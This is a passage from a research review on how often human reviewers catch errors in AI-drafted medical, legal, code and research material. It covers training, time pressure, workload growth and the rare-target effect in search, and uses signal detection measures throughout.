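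Experiments with financial drafts are even harder to find. Someone who checks an AI-written report against a company's accounts might be good at spotting wrong figures, because they have the source record in front of them, much like the radiologists in Corbière and colleagues' study. But this is a guess based on a different profession, and it doesn't extend to spotting an unjustified explanation of why profits fell.

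### Why the rates differ

The table compares the experiments. None of the accounts mentions a time limit, so the table gives the time reviewers took, where known.

| Reviewers | Material | Type of error | Errors per item | Time limit | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues) | AI draft replies to patients | Typo, outdated guidance, two missed emergencies | One in 4 of 18 drafts | None given | About 33%, judged by edits | Not given |
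| 27 radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Mammograms with a suggested category | Wrong category | One in 12 of 40 cases | None given | Not measured; right category in 20% to 46% of cases | Departed from 18% to 20% of correct suggestions |
| Three radiology readers (Acosta and colleagues) | Simulated AI drafts of scan reports | False findings and missed findings | One to three in half the drafts | None given; median 435 seconds | Not measured | Not measured |
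| Radiologists and trainees (Gertz and colleagues) | Radiology reports | Omissions, insertions, spelling, wrong side | Not given | None given; fastest reader 25 seconds | 80% to 89% | Not given |
| Four radiologists (Corbière and colleagues) | AI-rewritten scan reports, with the originals | Clinical errors in nine categories | Zero to seven | None given | Not measured; errors recorded equal 70% to 84% of the number planted | Not given |
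| Developers (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*) | Computer code | Problems with code quality | Not given | None given | Median of 50% | Not given |

In the experiments with high detection rates, radiologists only had to find errors, while the physicians had to find them as part of answering fictitious patients. The results therefore don't show that radiologists are better reviewers than family doctors. The typo in the medication name suggests that this difference in task may matter a lot. It was visible in the draft, like the spelling mistakes that Gertz and colleagues planted, yet at least 13 of 20 physicians sent it uncorrected.

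Errors are probably also harder to catch when the evidence for them is further from the draft. Reviewers can spot a typo from the draft alone. To catch the ketoacidosis, the physicians had to go back to the patient's message, which they had in front of them, and judge it themselves. To catch the outdated vaccination guidance, they needed information that was in neither text. Yet they missed all four errors at similar rates. Either the location of the evidence mattered less than how they were reading, or four errors are too few to show the difference. None of these experiments varied the location of the evidence while keeping the reviewers and the task the same.

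Of these errors, the vaccination guidance most resembles the three failures in this reference. It reads well, and a reviewer can recognise it as wrong only with outside information, as with an invented article or advice that the hospital never approved. The rates of 80% and more that Gertz and colleagues report are therefore a poor guide to such failures.

### Wrong statements and omissions

An AI draft can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Williams points out that a lawyer can check a false statement against the record, but nothing in a draft shows that a controlling case is missing. The lawyer can find that case only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to save them.

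Omissions also seem to be more common than invented facts in summaries of medical records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed ten physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false information five times. The tool used an early version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at once, which explains some of the gaps. But according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, a 2026 evaluation of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found omissions in 25 of 100 clinical summaries and hallucinations in two.

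Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. Their figures can't confirm this because they include only what the physicians noticed. If the statement is true, the real number of omissions was even higher. Biro and colleagues' results support it only weakly. Fifteen physicians missed that the reply about the child's symptoms left out the possibility of ketoacidosis, but at least 13 missed the typo.

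Omissions take more effort to find when the reviewer has more to read. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, timed doctors as they read simulated patient records, each covering ten consultations. The median was 7 minutes and 8 seconds, more than 70% of a standard ten-minute appointment in British general practice. GPT-4 produced a summary in 16 seconds. Doctors have to trust that the summary is complete unless they read the whole record, which removes most of the benefit of having a summary. However, doctors who rated the summaries with the full records beside them judged that GPT-4 was less likely than other doctors to omit important information.

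The dropped qualifier from the coffee study is much easier to catch, at least for a reviewer who has the original two sentences. An experiment on omissions must therefore specify which source the reviewers receive and how long it is. It also needs a rule for what counts as an omission, since every summary leaves out most of its source. A physician in the study by Kahl and colleagues complained that a summary failed to mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, but a doctor treating the same patient for a sprained ankle might not have considered that an omission.

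## Does general AI training make reviewers better at catching errors?

There is little evidence that general courses about AI help reviewers catch more errors, though organisations often respond to missed errors by sending reviewers on one. In one randomised experiment, a short lesson on ChatGPT's limits led students to reject more correct answers, but they accepted wrong ones about as often as before. Training people specifically to find faults has worked somewhat better, though the gain was small and didn't last.

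### Trained physicians with flawed advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ready-made recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources.

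The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians who didn't know which group the answers came from scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

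| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The scores appear to cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If so, they understate the harm in those three cases. If the errors affected only those cases, the reasoning score in them fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes some who never saw an error.

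The trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable to bad advice after taking an AI course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant took it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or a larger number, such as 30.

The trial doesn't report a detection rate either. It measured the quality of the physicians' reasoning, and the physicians, like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, could reach the right answer without noticing that the advice was wrong.

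In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have the same effect. This is a good objection, because both groups had AI advice and the only planned difference was whether it contained errors, so the trial measured the effect of bad advice. To test whether it matters that the advice came from a machine, the researchers would have had to show another group the same errors, presented as a colleague's opinion. The experiment in which education experts revised wrong scores included that comparison, with mixed results. Human authors can also mislead doctors, as they did when oncologists read exaggerated abstracts.

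Even if physicians would follow wrong advice from any source, the result is about as worrying for an organisation that relies on reviewers, because the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis. But the choice of remedy may change. A course on how language models work would address the wrong cause, and practice in checking a proposed diagnosis against the patient's symptoms might be more useful.

Both groups used AI, so the trial also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Advice that is wrong half the time might therefore be better than no advice, but the two trials may have used different cases, so their scores are hard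 to compare. The researchers say the earlier trial underscores the need for AI education. But all of its participants had AI training too, so the trial can show the value of access to a model but not whether the training helped.

### Telling physicians which cases to doubt

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to limit the harm. This time all 72 physicians, again with AI training, received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light. The second group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

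According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, were each to rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical benchmarks, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green if all three were fully confident.

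A physician who saw a red light therefore knew to doubt that recommendation before finding anything wrong with it. If the red lights fell mostly on the three faulty recommendations, the models did much of the detecting. The physicians still had to work out what was wrong and what the right diagnosis was. But the display didn't teach them how to find errors, so the gain probably came mainly from being told which cases to doubt.

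The published abstract can't confirm this because it doesn't separate the results for faulty and sound recommendations, or for each colour. A higher d′ in the group with lights wouldn't settle it either, because a reviewer who flags readily under a red light and reluctantly under a green one will get a higher d′ even if their own ability to judge the recommendations hasn't changed. A better test would be to remove the lights for some later cases, or to show a green light on a faulty recommendation and see whether physicians still object.

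An organisation that can provide such lights at work may not mind where the gain comes from. But the lights might work less well on real errors than they did in the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so the recommendation no longer matched what ChatGPT-5.1 would have written, and another model could easily rate it as wrong. When ChatGPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may well repeat it when rating the recommendation, and the other two models may too, in which case the physician would see a green or orange light on a wrong diagnosis.

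### Warnings and short lessons

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a control text or a longer lesson. The control text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The lesson also explained how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent about four minutes on the lesson and one minute on the control text.

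The students then solved eight mathematics puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong in four cases, and decided whether to use it. They believed the study was about motivation. The last two rows of the table are calculated from each group's averages.

| | Control text (17 students) | Longer text (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected | 44% | 51% |
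| Correct solutions rejected | 19% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | +0.51 | +0.15 |

The small increase in rejected wrong solutions was not statistically significant, but the increase in rejected correct ones was. The lesson seems to have made students more willing to reject ChatGPT's suggestions in general, and they became no better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The lower d′, which measures that ability, could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. If Puppart and Aru had used only wrong solutions, the lesson would have looked harmless and perhaps slightly helpful.

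Students who rejected a wrong solution hadn't necessarily understood it. Across both groups, students rejected wrong solutions 69 times but then chose the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Some of the rest had probably found a mistake and then made one of their own, but others may just have distrusted ChatGPT or wanted to try the puzzle themselves.

Other studies of warnings have had better results. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people recruited online rated the accuracy of answers written by a language model, some of which contained invented content. A warning about invented content lowered their ratings of the answers that contained it but had no significant effect on their ratings of genuine answers. However, lower ratings on a scale don't show how many participants would have stopped a faulty answer from being used.

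Puppart and Aru also summarise three earlier experiments with favourable results. Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of correct advice. Bo and colleagues found the same for reminders to verify AI output. Chiang and Yin told participants that the AI's performance drops on unfamiliar data, and this reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes, this information specified when to be suspicious.

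These results are inconclusive. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a real language model differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments. Their study was also so small that it could have missed a useful drop in how often people accepted wrong answers. But it does show that a warning can have a downside. In the nurse manager's case, she could send back sound summaries or spend time checking them unnecessarily.

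### Practice at finding faults

A longer and more practical lesson may help more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised judging whether a prompt would produce a useful answer, evaluating the answer and deciding whether to ask again. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each, and three of the six left out important information.

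The pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in a group that had not. They accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts too (74.4% against 79.2%), but that difference was not significant. After using an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

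The workshop probably worked better than the text the Estonian students read because the pupils practised the steps the researchers later measured, although on different topics. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The final sample of 116 also excludes 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so the workshop wouldn't have prepared them to find a fabricated reference.

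The best evidence on training adult reviewers comes from a randomised trial at *The BMJ*, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). Schroter, Black and colleagues assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. They sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training. Across all groups, they found an average of 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third.

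Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten trials, directly compares trained and untrained reviewers, using figures that appear to come from the same trial. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, so training raised the detection rate from 30% to 36%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90 errors. Even at the upper end, trained reviewers would have missed more than half of the errors.

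Accounts differ on which training worked. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in scientific publishing, reports that both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports an improvement only from the self-taught package. Both report that the improvement didn't last, and ASAPbio says it was no longer apparent six months after the training.

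ASAPbio also notes that trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection, which was reasonable because all the papers were badly flawed. But Schroter and colleagues included no sound papers, so their results can't show whether trained reviewers would have rejected more of those too. In the student study, the longer text did lead students to use fewer correct solutions. One advantage of the trial over the students' puzzles is that the researchers counted the errors reviewers identified.

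In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed that the study had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned this, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues conclude that editors shouldn't expect reviewers to detect most major errors, especially errors in a study's context. A reviewer who improves with training may therefore have improved only at catching faults that many reviewers could already see.

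Reminders seem to do even less. Cochrane found two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to check particular items on a reporting checklist. The published articles were only two percentage points more complete, a difference compatible with no effect. Reviewers may have ignored the emails, or authors may not have acted on the reviewers' comments.

No published trial seems to have taught reviewers to catch one specific kind of AI error, such as an invented reference, and then counted how many they caught. Such training could work better than *The BMJ*'s, because people can learn to look up a reference in an afternoon, but a short course can hardly teach them enough to judge a study's design. The benefit would still have to last after reviewers returned to ordinary work, which it didn't at *The BMJ*.

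### Feeling competent

People who know more about AI are not necessarily better at judging how well they use it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated their own performance. The study did not find the usual Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. Instead, the participants who knew most about AI overestimated themselves more than novices did.

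The study doesn't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence, because the researchers compared people who already differed. Confident people may be more inclined to learn about AI, or to say that they have. The researchers also looked at how people judged their own results, and someone can overrate those and still notice a faulty draft.

Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians received treatment recommendations from an AI system. Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the recommendation than those who said they were "extremely familiar". This doesn't show that the more familiar clinicians were better at catching errors, because agreeing less often helps only when the system is wrong, and the comparison doesn't separate good recommendations from bad ones.

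Asking people how much they know is a poor substitute for testing them. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they handled its advice no better. In the French workshop study, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking didn't reliably predict what they did with the chatbot.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found a similar problem among 185 medical students. The students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than the remaining students did. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change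 was for the better. The study had no group without the lecture, so the lecture may have helped somewhat.

### What the law asks for

An organisation may have a legal reason to train its staff even if the training doesn't improve detection. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so an organisation should check the current wording before planning its training. An employer could satisfy a duty of this kind by running a course for everyone, without finding out whether any participant can catch an invented reference. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of instruction, which would presumably have been enough for them to count as AI literate.

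Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems, is more demanding. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it. Noticing a malfunction is close to detecting an error, but the Article sets no detection rate and prescribes no test of the overseer.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The paper lists common but unfounded assumptions about oversight, including that operators know what to do and are able to do it. It also says that awareness of a system's limitations is not enough, and that the system itself should have safeguards that keep it within its intended function.

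The EDPS gives an example from Poland, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Employment advisers could override the algorithm but had too little training. Better training would have addressed only part of the problem, because advisers also had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

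The EDPS suggests training and displaying the system's confidence as possible responses to the mistakes that radiologists made with wrong mammogram suggestions. But it also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which describes a difficulty that training may not remove. Organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. In the earlier trial of trained physicians in Pakistan, the language model working alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who could consult it. On average, those physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers, though they would have copied its errors too.

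Bainbridge's point applies to diagnosis, and probably to causal claims that require expert knowledge of how a study was done. It applies much less to fabricated references, because the nurse manager doesn't need expertise beyond the model's to find out that an article doesn't exist. If someone has shown her what the hospital approved, she can also recognise that advice about Nurse 14 is outside the system's intended use, even if she couldn't give better advice herself.

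## How do time pressure and rare errors change what reviewers catch?

Reviewers catch a smaller share of faults when they have little time for each item and when faults are rare. The evidence on rarity is stronger, though almost all of it comes from people searching images, not reading drafts. Long hours of checking probably matter too, but there is little good evidence on how they affect people who review AI output.

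A nurse manager who has to review forty drafts between nine and noon has four and a half minutes for each, so she has to leave some checks out. By the thirtieth draft, her attention may have faded. If every draft so far has been sound, she also has little reason to expect a fault in the next, so she may stop looking sooner or need to be more suspicious before she flags anything. More time would let her do more checks but wouldn't make her expect a fault.

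### Fewer minutes for each draft

The effect of a deadline is easiest to predict for checks that take a roughly fixed time, such as looking up a reference. Suppose a draft has 50 references, each takes two minutes to look up, and the manager has 20 minutes. She can check ten. If she picks them at random and one of the 50 is fabricated, she has a 20% chance of finding it. If three are fabricated, she has about a 50% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all three are among the 40 she leaves unchecked is 40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48, or about 50%.

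| References checked, of 50 | Time needed | Chance of finding the fake if there is one | Chance of finding at least one of three | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | 10% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 20% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 50 minutes | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 50 | 100 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Finding one fake reference is useful even if the reviewer misses others, because it justifies checking the rest or sending the draft back. But if she checks ten of 50 references and all ten are real, that is weak evidence that the other 40 are real, especially because affected papers usually contain only one or two fakes.

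The table is based on the assumption that every look-up gives the right answer and takes the same amount of time. But a fabricated reference probably takes longer to check than a real one, because the reviewer has to search several databases before concluding that the work doesn't exist. Under a deadline, she may give up on the look-ups that would have exposed a fake.

Time limits probably affect detection of the other two failures differently. Comparing a draft with a one-page statement of intended use might take a couple of minutes, so reviewers could still do it on a tight schedule. Finding out how a study assigned people to groups can take much longer, and a reviewer who gets only halfway through the methods section may learn nothing useful.

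### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Time pressure can also change how much people rely on AI advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system's estimates. The system was very accurate on about half of the images. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

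The researchers counted a case as automation bias if a participant first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The threshold matters because DNA sequencing needs enough tumour cells to give a reliable result.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
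| Reliance on the AI's estimate, all images (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. That difference in size could be due to chance, because it comes from only 19 widely varying cases in each condition. Reliance also increased under time pressure, and that increase was statistically significant.

The 7% rate is not a miss rate, because the 280 estimates include many for which the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts can give different estimates for the same image two weeks apart. The experiment had no second round without AI to show how often they do.

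Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The AI's estimate influenced participants' final answers more with the countdown than without it, but still slightly less than their own first estimates did. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Both papers cite earlier studies with conflicting results. Rice and colleagues found that time pressure increased dependence on automation, while Rieger and Manzey found that time pressure reduced it. The direction of the effect may depend on whether following the advice is quicker than doing the task without it.

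Pathologists routinely estimate tumour cells at a glance, but checking a draft's references takes longer than ten seconds. Real deadlines also usually apply to a whole batch of work rather than to each item, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. Reviewers can then spend longer on a suspicious item and hurry through the rest, which matters when setting the time limit in a test.

The trained physicians in Pakistan and the people who checked a web agent's answers also worked under time limits. But each experiment set the same limit for everyone, so neither can show how many more errors people would have caught with more time.

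### How the workload has grown

At one software company, AI greatly increased the amount of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer.

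By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The number per reviewer had therefore doubled, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
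| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the extra work quickly. But reviewers can also approve good code without comment after reading it carefully.

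These figures measure workload and throughput, not whether reviewers caught defects. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues regard as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that this measure misses many defects. The AI tools may have caught some defects that people no longer looked for, or the defects may not have surfaced yet.

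The pattern may not be general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both before and after AI agents came into use. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for the gap.

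Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-written replies with what clinicians would write and measured workload by how much editing the replies needed. The AI replies were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate details, or didn't ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, but her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

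The researchers think physicians may spend more time editing longer AI drafts than writing their own replies. They haven't yet timed this or measured how many errors physicians miss. One of them, the family physician Tim Burdick, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. If longer drafts do need heavy editing, physicians will have less time to check whether the reply leaves out something important.

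### Hours of checking

Much of the older research on fading attention used vigilance tasks, in which people watch for a brief signal that may come at any moment and can miss it for good if their minds wander for two seconds. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these tasks with medical screening, where the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A draft also stays in view, so a manager who loses concentration can reread the paragraph. Tiredness may affect her more by making her reluctant to open a database for the thirtieth time.

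*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators gradually became less rigorous. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, each in a separate month. They increasingly accepted speculative content as "good enough". They also treated long answers and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant.

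In the last round, the researchers asked about things that don't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly replied that no such charter existed, then listed changes UNESCO had supposedly made in this area. None of the evaluators objected, although they knew what the experiment was for.

This is weak evidence that tiredness causes misses. The evaluators belonged to the research team, and both the questions and the evaluation form changed from round to round. The last questions were deliberately misleading, so the evaluators may have struggled because the task was harder. The team reported an overwhelming mental load, but it set no time limits and gave no detection rate.

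*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and contains no new measurements. Approval fatigue may depend as much on how rare harmful requests are as on how long people work, because someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests will expect the next one to be harmless too.

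### When faults are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using an artificial version of airport baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

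The total number of misses can still fall as targets become rarer. At those rates, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 targets when half the images contain one and three when 1% do. Similarly, if language models invent fewer references, reviewers may miss a larger share of them but could still miss fewer in total.

Researchers have since found this "prevalence effect" in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and breast cancers, and among professional airport screeners. The two main explanations are that searchers need more suspicion before reporting something odd (a higher criterion) and that they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports evidence for both. When targets are rare, people make fewer detections and fewer false alarms, and they look at fewer objects before deciding that nothing is there.

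With a higher criterion, the manager would notice an unfamiliar journal but let it pass. If she gave up sooner, she would never reach the end of the reference list. Only the higher criterion would clearly reduce her false alarms, because stopping early makes no difference to them if she would have passed the unread references anyway.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. People who nearly always press the "absent" button get used to pressing it quickly, sometimes before they can stop themselves. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. But haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect remained when other researchers made people wait before answering.

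It also doesn't fit well with the results of *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of all cases in the workload contained cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing they were in a study. The last two rows below are calculated from the published rates.

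| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | +0.16 | −0.28 |

In the test session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work. As expected, their criterion for reporting a cancer was higher at work. Their sensitivity was also lower at work, possibly because they searched less thoroughly, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

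The two settings differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the test session had no consequences for a patient, which may have made radiologists more willing to flag cases. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider the ideal experiment impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary cases had cancer.

Whether reviewers catch a fault may depend on how rare that type of fault is, as well as on how rare faults are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often finds wrong page numbers might therefore overlook the one draft a month that gives advice the hospital never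 approved.

The size of the prevalence effect is unknown for all three failures because these experiments used images. For fabricated references, the effect could be small if reviewers look up every reference, since a search won't find an invented article, no matter how rare such articles are. It could be large if they look up only the references that seem suspicious.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

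Many of the obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at made no difference, and studies disagree about whether having two people search helps. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Their 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and hardly ever reported one that wasn't there.

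Further experiments suggested that the extra displays worked mainly by making targets seem more common. They helped most with the kind of target they contained. If the same is true of text, planting invented references in a manager's drafts would make her more alert to invented references but do little to help her catch unsupported causal claims. An earlier version of the method also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

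Changing the question reviewers are asked may also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, who asked people which item most resembled the target instead of whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned in another study when researchers then asked whether the chosen item was a target.

For references, the second question doesn't have to depend on the reviewer's judgement. An organisation could ask the manager to look up the two references she finds most suspicious in every draft, whether or not she thinks any are fake. This would take only about four minutes per draft, including sound ones. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would work only if she can pick out fake references better than chance.

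### Why a test full of faults is misleading

Reviewers learn to expect faults when half of the drafts in a test are faulty, much as Becker's students did from the extra displays. They will probably flag drafts more readily than in a job where 2% are faulty, so their detection rate in the test will be higher than it would be on the job.

The table shows this for an invented reviewer with a d′ of 1.53, the same as reviewers A and B in the first section. In the test, the reviewer's criterion is neutral (c = 0). The last column shows what happens if it rises to +0.51 at work.

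| Per 1,000 drafts | Test, 50% faulty, c = 0 | Work, 2% faulty, c = 0 | Work, 2% faulty, c = +0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 22% | 22% | 10% |
| Faulty drafts flagged | 389 of 500 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sound drafts flagged | 111 of 500 | 218 of 980 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 78% | 7% | 11% |

The criterion is likely to rise because, as the middle column shows, a reviewer who kept flagging as readily as in the test would raise about 14 false alarms for every fault found. Colleagues would complain, and the reviewer would probably become more reluctant to flag.

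Signal detection theory also gives the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes in total, if a miss and a false alarm count as equally bad:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. When half of the drafts are faulty, the best criterion is 0. When 2% are faulty, it is 2.54, and this reviewer would catch only about 4% of the faults. Letting nearly everything through is therefore a sensible way to avoid mistakes unless the organisation makes clear that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The radiologists' criterion moved much less than the formula implies, perhaps because they knew how much a missed cancer matters.

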